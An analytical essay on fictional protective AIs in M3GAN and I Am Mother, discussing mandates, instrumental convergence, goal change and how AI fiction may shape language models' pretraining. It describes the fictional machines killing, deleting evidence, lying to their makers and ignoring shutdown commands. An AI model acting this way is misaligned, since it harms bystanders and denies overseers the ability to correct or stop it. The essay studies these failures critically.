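# Protective machines that kill in recent films: M3GAN, I Am Mother and Avengers: Age of Ultron

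## What a guardian machine is, and the three films

A guardian machine is a fictional machine whose task is to keep someone or something safe. In several films of the 2010s and 2020s, such a machine kills in the name of that task. Early in the horror comedy *M3GAN* (2022), Gemma, a roboticist at a toy company, gives a child-sized robot doll the job of protecting her orphaned niece, Cady, from physical and emotional harm. A neighbour's dog soon drags the doll through a hole in the fence and bites Cady's arm when she tries to rescue the doll. The doll lures the dog out by imitating its owner's voice and kills it. Raising Children Network, an Australian site for parents, lists this scene in its guide to the film's violence.

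The *mandate* is the protective task as the makers state it to the machine. The *ward* is whoever or whatever the mandate protects, which is a child here and the human species or a state of peace in other films. The phrase about physical and emotional harm is how fans word M3GAN's mandate on TV Tropes, a wiki that catalogues plot devices. They blame much of what follows on how few other instructions Gemma gave. She tells the doll to look after the girl and leaves it to work out the rest. A mandate against physical harm alone would cover dangers such as dogs and traffic, but including emotional harm extends it to anyone who makes the child unhappy, and eventually that will be everyone she knows.

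M3GAN's mandate is to keep a girl, Cady, safe. Nobody tells the machine to kill, but it kills a dog. The *licence for violence* is the point in the story, or in the machine's argument, at which the mandate supposedly permits killing. M3GAN's reasoning might be that Cady must be safe, the dog endangers Cady, and a dead dog endangers nobody, so the dog should die. All three premises may be true, but the conclusion does not follow, because mending the fence would also have kept Cady safe. To justify the killing, the machine needs a further premise, perhaps that protection outranks every other consideration, or that the surest method is always the right one. Guardian films differ mostly in where they find that premise and how much they do to make it plausible.

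A guardian machine can go wrong in at least two ways, which are easily confused. In a *literal reading*, it does exactly what its mandate says but ignores what its makers took for granted, such as not killing the neighbours' pets. In a *goal change*, it abandons the mandate and pursues something else, such as its own survival. Looper's *The Ending Of M3GAN Explained*, a scene-by-scene commentary, describes both in the film. The doll is devoted to Cady until very near the end, when it declares itself its own "new primary user". A more careful mandate might have prevented the first kind of failure, but no wording helps against a machine that has dropped its mandate.

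### The guardian template

The plot is old, and viewers recognise it. Film Colossus' *M3GAN explained* compares the doll to Skynet, the defence network of the *Terminator* films. The doll was supposed to protect Cady and Skynet was supposed to protect a country, but both reason their way to lethal violence. The *guardian template* is this recurring plot, in which a machine is given a protective task, concludes that people are the threat, and harms or rules them. It has six steps.

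1. Mandate. Someone names a ward and tells the machine to keep it safe.
2. Detection of a threat. The machine works out what endangers the ward. The story turns when the answer is a person, or people in general.
3. Licence. The machine, or the film on its behalf, treats the mandate as permission to use violence.
4. Concealment. The machine hides what it has done, or what it intends, from people who would object. When Gemma checks M3GAN's video files, the recordings from the times of the deaths turn out to be corrupted.
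5. Resistance to being switched off. M3GAN has a spoken off-command, and the doll learns first to fake obedience to it and then to ignore it.
6. Ending. The humans destroy the machine, put another in its place, or come to terms with it.

A machine whose only goal is to protect its ward already has a reason to lie and to stay on, because it can't protect anyone while it is off, and its makers will try to shut it down if they learn it has killed. Concealment and resistance therefore need not be signs of malice or a will to live. This is an example of instrumental convergence, in which very different goals call for the same intermediate steps. In Scraps from the Loft's transcript of the sequel, *M3GAN 2.0 (2025)*, a cybersecurity expert recalls a college joke about an AI that would destroy the whole world to make as many paper clips as possible. He tells Cady that M3GAN, too, was "just a machine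 trying to achieve an objective". If he is right, the first three steps are enough to produce the next two, and a story can reach its climax without the machine's goal changing.

Fans have long had names for these steps. The TV Tropes entry for *M3GAN* includes "Gone Horribly Right", for an invention that does its job too well, and "Knight Templar Big Sister", for a protector who will hurt anyone on a loved one's behalf. The label for the ignored command to turn off is "'Second Law' My Ass!", after the rule in Isaac Asimov's robot stories that a robot must obey human orders. "The End... Or Is It?" is the name for the last shot, in which a smart-home camera turns by itself to follow the survivors.

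Not every film follows the steps in order or gives them equal weight. Ultron, the machine in the Avengers film, attacks its makers openly almost as soon as it wakes, and the people it hides its full plan from are its own recruits. In *I Am Mother*, the audience sees that something is being hidden long before learning what it is. Many other killer machines don't fit this pattern. Amelia, the android antagonist of *M3GAN 2.0*, is a military weapon for infiltration and assassination. A guardian machine differs from a weapon like this because the puzzle is why it kills at all, rather than why it has turned on its own side.

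### Three films and their wards

Gerard Johnstone directed *M3GAN* from a screenplay by Akela Cooper, who wrote the story with the producer James Wan. The name is short for Model 3 Generative Android. The doll's only ward is Cady, a girl whose parents have died in a car crash. Her aunt Gemma takes her in but has no idea how to raise a grieving child, and Gemma's boss wants a new product. Gemma pairs Cady with an untested prototype, which seems to solve both problems. The doll teaches Cady, consoles her and nags her to wash her hands before it turns violent, and much of the film is comedy about parents who hand their children over to devices.

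The machine in the Australian thriller *I Am Mother* (2019) has a far larger ward, the human species. Grant Sputore directed the film, and Michael Lloyd Green wrote the screenplay from a story by the two of them. After an extinction event, a robot called Mother grows a girl from a stored embryo in a sealed bunker and raises her, with the rest of humanity to follow. The girl, known only as Daughter, studies ethics for an exam and believes that the air outside is poisonous. When a wounded woman arrives at the airlock, Daughter has to decide which of the two adults is lying to her, and the answer depends on what Mother has already done for the good of the species.

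Joss Whedon wrote and directed *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015), the eleventh film in Marvel's series of connected superhero stories. Its ward, world peace, is the most abstract of the three. The inventor Tony Stark and the scientist Bruce Banner, both members of the Avengers team, finish a global defence program without telling their colleagues, using an artificial intelligence they found inside a captured sceptre. The program, Ultron, becomes sentient and decides that human extinction is the way to bring peace.

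The wards differ in how much killing they can survive. If the ward is one child, the machine can kill only other people, because it fails outright if she dies. A species can survive the deaths of nearly all its members. Peace, if it means only that nobody is fighting, does not require any people at all. So the more abstract the ward, the more violence a literal reading of the mandate permits.

The films differ greatly in reach. *Age of Ultron* cost an estimated 365 million dollars after tax rebates and similar savings, and took about 1.4 billion in cinemas, the fourth-highest total of 2015. *M3GAN* earned 181.8 million dollars worldwide, about fifteen times its budget of 12 million, according to The Numbers' *Box Office History for M3GAN Movies*. A clip of the doll dancing spread on social media before the release, and Fortune (2023) credited "strong buzz and viral dancing memes" for an opening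 weekend above expectations. The film sold some 9.1 million tickets in the United States and Canada, according to *M3GAN* in the UCSF Smokefree Media Archive, a database that tracks smoking on screen. The sequel had twice the budget but took only 39.1 million dollars, according to The Numbers, and a spin-off, *Soulm8te*, went straight to streaming in August 2026.

*I Am Mother* took $643,593 in cinemas, but that figure is a poor guide to its audience. Netflix bought the American rights after the film premiered at the Sundance festival and released it in several countries in June 2019. A distributor had planned an Australian cinema run for July, but the film went to Netflix there too.

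Ticket sales are also a poor guide to how much people write about a film. *M3GAN* earned roughly 280 times as much in cinemas as *I Am Mother*, but the review aggregator Rotten Tomatoes lists only about four times as many reviews for it (315 against 75). A small film can still prompt a fair amount of writing, and these stories reach a language model as text.

### How a language model learns from text

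A language model is an AI system that learns to predict text; chat assistants and AI agents are built on such models. It learns from a *training corpus*, an enormous collection of mostly web pages, which software cuts into tokens (words or pieces of words). In *pretraining*, the first and largest stage, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the actual next token more probable. This process repeats across the whole corpus. To predict well, the model has to learn whatever helps, including grammar, chemistry and how a story about a robot nanny usually goes. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained research models of 6.9 billion parameters, small by commercial standards, on 500 billion tokens of web text, then "midtrained"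 them on another 50 billion tokens that included longer and higher-quality documents.

At this point the model can continue almost any document but has no settled character. *Post-training* turns it into an assistant. Tice and colleagues used a fairly standard recipe. The model first imitates 2.15 million sample conversations, then learns from 270,000 pairs of answers, with the better answer in each pair marked. Both sets included safety examples. Even counting two passes, the conversations came to about 4 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of the pretraining text. Token counts do not measure influence, and post-training targets behaviour more directly than web pages do. Still, the model has already read a great deal about what artificial assistants are like before post-training begins.

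Much of that reading is fiction, or commentary on fiction. A developer who tells a pretrained model that it is an AI assistant is in effect asking it to predict what an AI assistant would do next, and the corpus includes M3GAN and Skynet as well as instruction manuals. *Alignment Pretraining* uses the term *alignment prior* for the range of good and bad behaviour that a pretrained model draws on when it has to play a particular character. To study where the prior comes from, the team built a blocklist that caught general discussion of AI and unflattering mentions of intelligent non-human beings, such as HAL 9000, the murderous ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It flagged 9.30 per cent of the pretraining data, or some 46 billion tokens. That is a generous upper estimate of the amount of AI storytelling in the corpus, because the filter also caught factual writing about AI. Films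 about guardian machines can only account for a small fraction of the rest.

The small share of training text about guardian machines may be a concern because it is lopsided. A horror film about a doll that minds a child needs the doll to become dangerous, so the guardians people write about at length are mostly ones that kill. On the other hand, a model good enough to predict both a plot summary and a safety manual has presumably learned to tell them apart, and post-training may override whatever it learned from the stories. Settling the question requires an experiment that trains otherwise identical models on different text about AI and compares how they behave.

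## Protecting one child: the mandate in M3GAN

Gemma gives M3GAN its mandate: "Your goal is to protect Cady from harm, both physical and emotional." In the dialogue collected by Movie Quotes and More, this line follows a short conversation about death. M3GAN recites a definition of death that it has looked up, and Gemma asks it not to make a big deal of the matter, because everything dies. When M3GAN asks whether it will die too, she changes the subject. Gemma thus plays down death just before telling M3GAN to protect a child, which is poor preparation for the task.

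Gemma had already made Cady M3GAN's ward. When she introduced them, she had Cady hold her fingers in place and say her name, which made Cady M3GAN's *primary user*. Gemma, who had not found time to add parental controls, promised Cady that the doll would be hers alone.

In *M3GAN*, the Writing Studio's feature on the making of the film, the screenwriter Akela Cooper describes a stronger order. Gemma tells the doll to "protect Cady at all costs", and "the doll takes it literally". The producer James Wan had asked for Gemma's own programming to cause the killings, which Cooper thought made the story more heartbreaking.

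In the sentence above, Gemma names the ward and two kinds of harm, but she doesn't say what M3GAN may do to other people while protecting Cady. She also doesn't use the phrase "at all costs". A babysitter who heard that phrase from a nervous parent would take it as emphasis, but a literal machine would take it as an instruction to rank Cady above everybody else, and the mandate itself would then license violence.

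### The killings in order

Of all M3GAN's killings, the dog's is the easiest to defend. The dog had already bitten Cady, and Gemma had threatened to put it down herself if its owner, Celia, didn't. Gemma had then tried legal means, without success. M3GAN could believe it was finishing what a human had started, though mending the fence would have been enough to protect Cady.

On an outing in the woods, Cady meets Brandon, a much bigger boy. He presses a spiky chestnut into her hand, then carries M3GAN off, throws it to the ground and slaps it. By the time the doll moves, he is alone with it and some way from Cady. M3GAN tells him that boys without manners grow up to be bad men, tears off part of his ear and says, "This is the part where you run." He runs, and the doll gallops after him on all fours. He tumbles down a bank onto a road, where a car hits him.

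M3GAN may not have planned for the car to hit Brandon, but Cady faced only a sore hand and the prospect of more bullying if she saw him again. Grabbing his ear ended the immediate threat, and adults at the outing could have dealt with the rest. The remark about bad men suggests that M3GAN was also punishing him for what he might do to other people years later, and nobody had asked it to protect them.

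Gemma's neighbour Celia hammers on the window because her dog is missing and she blames Gemma. M3GAN corners Celia in her garden shed and attacks her with a pressure hose, a nail gun and insecticide, according to the scene-by-scene account on the comic review site Channel Awesome. An angry neighbour is frightening for a child, so M3GAN could claim the attack fell under the emotional half of her mandate. But Gemma could have called the police, and Celia was angry only because M3GAN had killed her dog.

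A detective notices that Gemma was also nearby when Brandon died, and Gemma begins to suspect the doll. Kinolab's *M3GAN (2022)*, a catalogue of clips from the film, places Gemma's confrontation with M3GAN at an hour and five minutes. Gemma has found that M3GAN deleted some of its own data, and three minutes later in the film she decides to delay the launch. Deleting the recordings serves to keep M3GAN in the house rather than to protect Cady directly. In *Is the artificial intelligence in M3GAN a real threat?*, Crump points out that the doll also dodges questions about Brandon, and suggests that it became so good at lying because the people around it lie.

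The deletion is evidence that M3GAN understands Gemma would object to the boy's death, since M3GAN would otherwise have had no reason to hide it. Gemma took it for granted that M3GAN should not kill, and M3GAN kills despite knowing this.

Gemma and her colleagues take the doll to the lab to find out what has gone wrong. It half-strangles one of them, Cole, with a cable, starts an explosion and walks out. David, Gemma's boss, dies next, and his death is the hardest to explain. He shouts at his staff and has used Cady's grief to sell toys, but he has not threatened her, and nobody at the company was keener to put M3GAN on sale. The doll dances towards him down a corridor, takes the blade from a paper cutter and stabs him. Then it kills his assistant, Kurt, who is cowering in the lift and has seen everything. M3GAN could have run past both men, though it could argue that it had to get home to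 Cady and that witnesses would raise the alarm.

By this point the doll is mostly responding to problems it caused. The dog's death brought Celia to the window, the two human deaths brought the detective, and the detective's visit led Gemma to the video files. A protector that considered the consequences of its own violence would have had a strong reason to stop after killing the dog.

### How emotional harm reaches Gemma

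For a while, M3GAN fulfils the emotional half of its mandate by comforting Cady. At the pitch meeting, 39 minutes in, Cady breaks down because she is afraid of forgetting her parents. The doll invites her to share something special about them and promises to keep it safe. Some of the executives are in tears. Seven minutes later, according to Kinolab's list, M3GAN interrupts Cady's session with a therapist, Lydia, and accuses her of making the girl cry. When Lydia replies that she didn't mean to, M3GAN answers, "And yet, that's what happened."

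That answer commits the doll to a very wide definition of a threat, one that includes anyone who makes Cady cry, whatever their intentions and whatever purpose the tears might serve. A therapist has to let a grieving child be sad, and dentists, swimming teachers and anyone who enforces a bedtime also have to upset children at times. M3GAN does Lydia no physical harm, but Lydia already counts as a threat under this definition. The doll's own promise to Cady goes further than Gemma's order did. Movie Mistakes, a site for film errors and quotations, gives it as "I won't let anything harm you. Ever again."

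Cady's guardian, Gemma, causes her more of this ordinary distress than anyone else. Gemma works too much, and when she does try to parent, she sets limits. She insists that M3GAN is only a toy. Cady throws a chair at a window and hits Gemma. When Cady protests that Gemma can't tell her what to do, Gemma replies that this is what a guardian is for, a line Creepy Catalog lists among its favourites. Gemma is right, but under M3GAN's definition, the guardian's job is now a source of harm.

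Lydia has warned Gemma that Cady's attachment to the doll may become too hard to untangle. Once Cady depends on M3GAN, switching it off will hurt her, so the emotional half of the mandate becomes a reason to keep it on. A machine ordered to prevent only physical harm could argue that it had to stay on in case of future danger, but M3GAN can argue that its removal would itself harm Cady. By that reasoning, Gemma becomes the largest threat left because she intends to remove it.

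M3GAN plans to push a pen into Gemma's brain and leave her alive but paralysed, which it calls "palliative care". It tells Cady that Gemma is unfit to be a mother and that this is how they can stay a family. The plan is a horribly coherent way to carry out the mandate, because Cady would keep both her aunt and her doll, and Gemma could no longer forbid anything.

### The missing weight

A constructed example makes the fault easier to locate; none of its numbers come from the film. Suppose a bully will cause Cady 10 units of harm if nobody steps in. Telling an adult cuts this to 4, since adults are slow and can't be everywhere. Killing the boy cuts it to 0 but costs other people, including the boy and his family, 1,000 units. Let *w* be the weight that the machine gives to harm to others. If *w* is 1, everybody counts as much as Cady, and if *w* is 0, nobody else counts at all. The machine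 chooses the action with the lowest total:

total = harm to Cady + *w* × harm to others

| Action | Harm to Cady | Harm to others | Total if *w* = 0 | Total if *w* = 0.004 | Total if *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Tell an adult | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Kill the boy | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 4 | 1,000 |

Killing beats telling an adult only if 1,000*w* is less than 4, so *w* must be below 0.004. A machine at that threshold cares 250 times as much about harm to Cady as about the same harm to anybody else, and it is still undecided between the two options. Parents are partial to their own children, but a parent with *w* at 0.1 would compare a total of 100 for killing the boy with 4 for telling the teacher. M3GAN could care just as much about Cady and still leave Brandon alive if it gave everyone else a weight even slightly above 0.004, so its wish to protect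 her is not the fault.

The machine's choice also depends on which options it considers. If it doesn't consider telling an adult, it compares killing only with doing nothing, and it chooses to kill whenever *w* is below 0.01. A machine with *w* at 0.007 would then kill the boy, although it would have told the teacher if it had considered that option.

The table also assumes, in M3GAN's favor, that the killing does Cady no harm. The doll reads Cady's face and scores her emotions. After Brandon's death it scans her in the car and scores her guilt at 100 points, yet it goes on to kill Celia. Those points are not the units of the example, but the same reasoning applies. If the killing leaves Cady with *g* units of guilt and fear, its total is *g* + 1,000*w*. Once *g* is above 4, telling an adult is the better choice even when *w* is 0. So a machine concerned only with Cady might still have had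 reason to spare Brandon, as long as it took the emotional half of its mandate seriously.

Viewers may themselves give the victims' lives less weight. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Movie Review*, liked that the early victims are so nasty that part of the audience will guiltily cheer the robot on. If M3GAN had killed a shy boy over an accidental shove, the film's logic would have been the same, but far fewer people would have sided with the doll.

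In the 1988 film *Child's Play*, the doll Chucky contains the soul of a dead murderer. In Lars Klevberg's 2019 remake, he is a networked toy designed to be a child's best friend, and a dismissed factory worker deliberately disables his safety limits. A lonely boy called Andy gets him as a present. Chucky kills the family cat after it scratches Andy, then kills Andy's mother's boyfriend, whom Andy hates. He has also seen Andy and his friends laughing at a slasher film and concluded that they enjoy violence. Up to this point he closely resembles M3GAN, although Gemma never gave M3GAN the restraints that the factory worker removes from Chucky. But Chucky goes on to kill a kind neighbour because Andy has made friends with her. He is no longer trying to make Andy happy and is protecting his own place as Andy's best friend.

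Cooper told the Los Angeles Times, in *The writer behind 'M3GAN' on its bonkers horror*, that the team wanted to set M3GAN, an AI companion, apart from Chucky, the doll in *Child's Play*. However, the remake of *Child's Play* had already given Chucky software before *M3GAN* was released.

### Literal reading or goal change

Cooper began with "Her programming" when Creative Screenwriting asked what drives M3GAN, in *If Something Is Broken, You Throw It Away. You Don't Fix It*, and added that there is also a sympathetic angle. This explanation works well for the first half of the film, because the dog, Brandon and Celia had all hurt or frightened Cady, or at least her household. The Writing Studio feature also raises the possibility that the doll perceives threats that do not exist, but the dog was a real threat, since it had just bitten a child.

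M3GAN is literal only in that it treats everything Gemma left unsaid as optional. It does not misread commands as a computer might, because it understands sarcasm, grief and when to hide a body. It also overlooks the guilt its killing has caused, which a strictly literal reading of "emotional harm" would include.

A line near the end seems to overturn this account. After Cady uses Bruce, a robot Gemma built in college, to tear M3GAN in half, she orders the doll to turn off. It replies that this won't work any more, because "I have a new primary user now: me." If M3GAN means what it says, its goal has changed. The newsletter The Grey Matter finds this change unconvincing and calls it a "Terminator turn" after a run of fairly plausible behaviour.

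The complaint is reasonable. Suppose a machine's only goal is to keep Cady safe, and it considers replacing that goal with keeping itself safe. It has to judge the change by its current goal, and the change would leave nobody guarding Cady, so it should refuse. It should resist a change of goal for the same reason that it resists being turned off. The Grey Matter suggests a line that would have kept the logic intact: "If I let you turn me off, how can I protect Cady?"

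One defence of the film is that M3GAN may never have had exactly the goal Gemma gave it. In the comments under Aaronson's review, Yair Halberstadt points out that the objective engineers use to train a neural network need not be the one the finished network pursues. Halberstadt's example is a program that learns to walk towards a target which, in training, is always on the right. If the target moves to the left, the program may keep walking right. Perhaps M3GAN learned something like "stay with Cady and remove whatever gets in the way", which looked the same as protecting her until Cady herself got in the way. Aaronson replied that he knew the distinction and meant only that the doll convincingly appears to pursue the goal until near the end. The film doesn't include enough about M3GAN's training to determine which goal it learned.

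The phrase "primary user" permits a simpler explanation. Perhaps M3GAN takes the order to mean that it must protect its primary user, who is at first Cady. If the doll makes itself the primary user, the order would then require it to protect itself from physical and emotional harm. But Gemma's sentence names Cady and does not mention a primary user, so M3GAN would have to reinterpret the order rather freely.

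A bolder suggestion is that M3GAN is lying and has not changed its goal. Aaronson reports that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz worked out in a long reply how the doll's strangest behaviour could still serve Cady. Perhaps M3GAN even planned its own destruction to bring the girl and her aunt together. Aaronson worries that a sufficiently clever critic could find such an explanation whatever the film had shown. That seems right, because if saving Cady and attacking her both count as evidence that M3GAN is protecting her, we learn little from either.

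M3GAN's mandate to protect Cady is probably still in force until Cady sides with her aunt, Gemma. All four people are dead before M3GAN announces its new user, so the announcement can't explain their deaths unless the change had already happened in secret. There are a few hints that it had. The doll asks early on whether it will die, and when Celia asks what it is, it replies that it has been wondering the same thing. But M3GAN is still talking about Cady in its final argument with Gemma. It accuses Gemma of installing "a learning model you could barely comprehend" and leaving it to work everything out alone, and it vows not to let her do the same to Cady.

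Neither account easily explains why M3GAN kills David and Kurt. The reason may lie in the making of the film, since a slasher film needs a killing spree in its last act whether or not the killer's goal requires one. Cooper's script was gorier and had a higher body count, and Wan asked for a couple of the victims to live. "I didn't write M3GAN dancing; I wrote her on a killing spree," Cooper says in the Writing Studio feature. Gerard Johnstone, the director, added the dance.

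### How hard the problem looks

Reviewers who take the film seriously as a story about AI disagree over whether it makes the problem look difficult enough. In *Digital Girl in an Analog World*, Pearce and Sorg (2023) briefly describe a standard Frankenstein plot that follows when Gemma gives her niece a robot "with poorly defined parameters". This could suggest that better parameters would have been enough. Aaronson, who was working on AI safety at OpenAI when he saw the film, comes close to saying so.

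Aaronson thought the first 80 per cent or so was among the best films about AI he had seen, because M3GAN kills only to further its mission and the plot does not drop that mission for convenience. He also wondered how much the recent boom in language models had shaped the script. It probably had little influence, since Cooper told the Los Angeles Times that the writing dated from five years earlier. But Aaronson saw the murders as "a trivially fixable alignment failure", *alignment* being the field's word for getting an AI to pursue what people want from it. He added that the real problem is not easy, and that his argument was about M3GAN in particular. If a machine can understand a child's wishes well enough to care for her brilliantly, it can also understand Asimov's First Law, which forbids robots to harm humans, and that this law comes before obedience to its user. Curry (2023) also thought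 of Asimov's laws when reviewing the film. Aaronson found it slightly ludicrous that everything should depend on Gemma not having had time to install the right safety modules, much as *Jurassic Park* could seem to be a lesson about backup power for electric fences.

The arithmetic above partly supports Aaronson. A weight of 0.01 on other people would have saved the boy in the example, and nobody would need to measure that weight accurately. The method that made M3GAN care about Cady might also make it give Brandon that much weight.

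But a machine can understand a rule without giving it any weight, and M3GAN's deleted files suggest that it already understood this one. The second half of Asimov's First Law, which Aaronson includes in his paraphrase, also says that a robot must not allow humans to come to harm. This is another protective mandate, extended to everyone in the world. Neither the law nor a larger *w* would help Lydia much. Interrupting a therapy session does the therapist little harm, so a machine that gives full weight to other people may still do it every time Cady cries. To stop, it would need a better idea of what is good for Cady, including the things that make her miserable for an hour. Parents argue about that all their lives, so it may well be harder to fix than the murders.

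The Grey Matter, a newsletter, argues that the film does a good job of showing how a harmless-sounding order fails when a machine follows it to the letter, but makes the decision to stop look far too easy. Gemma seems to be the only person in the world building such a machine, and the only reason to keep it on is her promotion. The newsletter suggests that M3GAN could have been working on a cure for cancer while Cady slept, so that switching it off would mean giving up that research. It also suggests adding a few competitors, since when a real company stops, another may continue.

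Crump finds more of that pressure in the film, where David wants the doll in shops by Christmas and Gemma goes along with it until she suspects murder. The roboticist Ronald Arkin told Crump that companies neglect the precautionary principle, the idea that people should understand what a new technology will do before they release it, partly for fear of losing their lead. In Strange Horizons, Clark Seanor defends the characters' intelligence. Gemma and her colleagues sound like people who know their work, but they fail to consider some of the consequences and carry on after the problems become obvious. This account is fairer than Pearce and Sorg's joke about parameters, because Gemma had several chances to stop after she wrote the mandate.

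### Who should have been looking after Cady

Many of the people who made or reviewed the film think the mistake came earlier, when Gemma gave a grieving child to a machine. Cooper told the Los Angeles Times that Gemma "pawns the child off" on the doll, and that the lesson is that you can't do this with human beings. Johnstone, a new father when he took the job, saw the story as a morality tale about parents and screens. He says in the Writing Studio feature that if you hand your child to a machine like M3GAN, "good luck getting them back". Gemma's colleague Tess objects that the doll was supposed to support parents and that Gemma is using it to replace them, but Gemma defends herself by saying that Cady is not her child.

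Seanor develops this into an argument that doesn't depend on any deaths. Some activities, such as bringing up a bereaved girl, consist of one person understanding another, and something is lost as soon as a machine takes them over, however safe the machine is. On this view, a M3GAN with a perfect *w* would still be a failure. The film gives Seanor some support, since Lydia worries about the doll when, as far as she knows, it has only been kind. But the film also makes the alternative look poor. Before M3GAN arrives, Cady's aunt Gemma keeps her own toys in their boxes and can't find a bedtime story. Gemma says the doll has made Cady happier than at any time since her parents died, and this may be true.

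Johnstone later shifted some of the responsibility from M3GAN to its upbringing. Speaking about the sequel in SlashFilm's *M3GAN 2.0's Deeper Meaning*, he asked whether M3GAN was entirely bad or behaved as it did because of "how Gemma trained her", and whether better guidance could have taught it right from wrong. His questions treat the doll as a second neglected child, and they fit its complaint that Gemma installed a learning model and hoped for the best.

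Michael Eden (2024), in *A Sentimental Android?*, ranks the film's anxieties, putting the role and behaviour of women first, corporations and consumer culture second, and technology last. He argues that M3GAN embodies an ideal of the poised, self-governing, successful woman, and that the doll spends most of the film trying to do good. In his reading, its ruined face marks the point where viewers should transfer their sympathy to Gemma, who can then become the right kind of woman, with a career and a child.

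Eden's reading suggests a reason for the change of primary user. If the story has to end with Gemma as a mother, M3GAN has to give up that role, and destroying a doll still devoted to Cady would be painful. M3GAN's declaration that it now serves itself removes that difficulty. Eden perhaps underrates how much of the plot depends on M3GAN being a machine with an instruction, since a human nanny would not need to be told not to kill the neighbours. But his reading does explain why so much of the blame falls on Gemma, while nobody asks whether David, who wanted the doll in every home by Christmas, would have made a good father before he is killed.

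## Protecting a species instead of its members: I Am Mother

In *M3GAN* the audience hears Gemma give the order, but the people who built Mother never appear in *I Am Mother*, so the robot has to explain its mandate itself. In the infirmary, it tells a wounded stranger who has just shot it and is refusing its penicillin, "My primary directive is to care for humanity," and adds that if it wanted her dead it would only have to leave. *Mother* (Green, 2016), an early draft of the screenplay written three years before the film's release, already contains this speech, and the film keeps most of the draft's plot.

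The word "humanity" can mean all living people, or it can mean the species, which continues as its members die and others are born. Mother cares for humanity in the second sense. Mother treats people as a librarian treats books, which can be thrown out and replaced when they wear out, rather than as a father treats his children. Daughter takes most of the film to find this out.

### What the viewer learns, and when

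The draft opens in a bunker, with explosions in the distance. A robot called Mother wakes, thaws one embryo from a large store and brings up the baby in a nursery built for hundreds. When the girl asks why there are no other children, Mother tells her that there were wars, that nothing outside survived and that the air is unsafe. At first, the story is that people killed one another and a patient machine is raising the first of their successors. Mother adds that humans can be wonderful "when steered properly". *I Am Mother*, the shooting script (Green, 2017), keeps the remark that humans can be wonderful but omits "when steered properly", perhaps because the phrase gave too much away.

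Daughter, now nearly seventeen, then learns in stages that Mother's story is false. First she catches a mouse. A live animal is some evidence that the world outside is habitable, and Mother incinerates it. Then a stranger arrives at the airlock, breathing without a mask, and says that robots like Mother have been hunting people for years. Mother concedes that it misled Daughter about the outside to spare her a frightened childhood, and describes itself as a fail-safe that switches on if humanity dies out. It also claims to be "governed by different parameters" from the robots outside, a line quoted at the top of the page for The Next Reel's podcast episode *I Am Mother*. This claim turns out to be false, because one mind controls Mother and all the other robots.

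Daughter sits an exam, scores 93 per cent and is allowed to choose an embryo as her reward. That night she breaks into Mother's cabinet to check a claim about a bullet, and finds that Mother lied about that too. She notices that her own file is labelled APx03, which implies that there were an APx01 and an APx02. The second file describes a blond girl of seven who scored 58 per cent, and is marked "PROJECT ABORTED". Daughter finds a child's jawbone in the incinerator.

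Daughter escapes with the stranger, learns that the promised community of survivors does not exist, and goes back for her newborn brother. Mother then explains for the first time that it has been raising her "to make a better human", smarter and more ethical than the old kind. When Daughter brings up all the people who died, Mother replies that the failure of the species was inevitable. Mother comes no closer to confessing in the draft, but in the finished film it admits that it started the extinction because it had concluded that people would destroy themselves unless somebody reformed them.

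The film includes a clue to the stranger's origin that the draft lacks. *The Artistic Pro-Life Theme in Netflix's I Am Mother* (Travis, 2019) reports that captions at the start place the story one day after the extinction, with 63,000 embryos in store, and that a later caption gives the count as 13,867 days, or about 38 years. Daughter is a teenager, so she can't be the baby from the opening scene. Travis estimates that the stranger is in her late thirties, so she could be Mother's first child. The film never confirms this, but near the end Mother tells the stranger that it let her live only because she was useful. In the draft, the robot that comes to kill her calls her the last "of an outmoded breed", which suggests an ordinary survivor of the old humanity.

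The confession takes up about three of the draft's 101 pages, and the film too spends far more time on who is lying than on whether Mother might be right. That may be why critics mostly approved of it without much enthusiasm. Travis summed up the reviews as mixed, a bit better than mediocre, while Rotten Tomatoes, which counts a mild recommendation as favourable, lists 89 per cent of them as favourable, with an average mark of 7 out of 10. The screenplay had earlier appeared on the 2016 Black List, a list of the unproduced scripts that film executives liked best.

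### The argument in steps

Mother never sets out its reasoning in order, but the confession supplies enough for a reconstruction.

1. Human life is worth more than anything else.
2. Humanity, if left alone, was going to destroy itself.
3. People whom Mother raised properly from birth would not.
4. So Mother may kill the people now alive and raise others in their place.

The argument is consistent only if "human life" in the first step means the continued existence of humans, whichever humans they are. Most people would accept that step because they take it to mean that each person's life is precious, but that reading contradicts the fourth step. TV Tropes lists Mother's interpretation under "Exact Words", its label for orders that someone carries out to the letter, and attributes it to Mother's utilitarian programming. The interpretation is literal, and Mother's goal never changes. But the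 mandate has two literal readings, and Mother has chosen the one that allows eight billion deaths to count as caring for humans.

It is reasonable to value the species as well as the people in it. If everyone alive chose not to have children and died peacefully at ninety, many of us would think something terrible had happened, although nobody had been wronged. But the species can matter without having claims of its own. Its members can be afraid and ask someone to stop, which the species cannot do. Mother's argument works only if the value of the species entirely cancels its members' claims. Her disregard for every individual sounds more impartial than M3GAN's near-total disregard for everyone except Cady, but it is much more dangerous.

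### The lesson about the doctor

Before the stranger arrives, the film raises this conflict in an ethics lesson that prepares Daughter for her exam. A doctor has five patients who will die without various organ transplants. A sixth comes in with a dangerous but curable condition and is a match for all five. If the doctor treats the sixth patient, the five die, but if the doctor does nothing, the sixth dies and the five live. Mother asks what the doctor should do.

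Philosophers usually discuss a harsher version, in which a surgeon would have to cut up a healthy visitor. In Mother's version, the doctor only has to withhold a cure, which makes it easier to favor saving the five. It also makes the case less like Mother's own actions, since she killed people who would otherwise have gone on living.

Daughter hasn't finished the reading, so Mother reminds her of the "fundamental axiom" in Jeremy Bentham's *A Fragment on Government* (1776). Bentham founded utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. In Mother's wording, the doctor must minimise the pain of the greatest number possible. Bentham wrote instead of the greatest *happiness* of the greatest number. The difference matters because a world with nobody in it would satisfy a rule that only minimises pain. Mother works to repopulate the world, so it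 cannot be following the rule it teaches.

Mother then makes the doctor the only possible donor. Daughter remembers that Auguste Comte, the French philosopher who coined the word "altruism", thought we should live for others, but she does not entirely agree. She would first want to know something about the five patients, because if they were murderers, she might be giving her life for people who would do more harm. Mother asks whether every human has an equal right to life and happiness.

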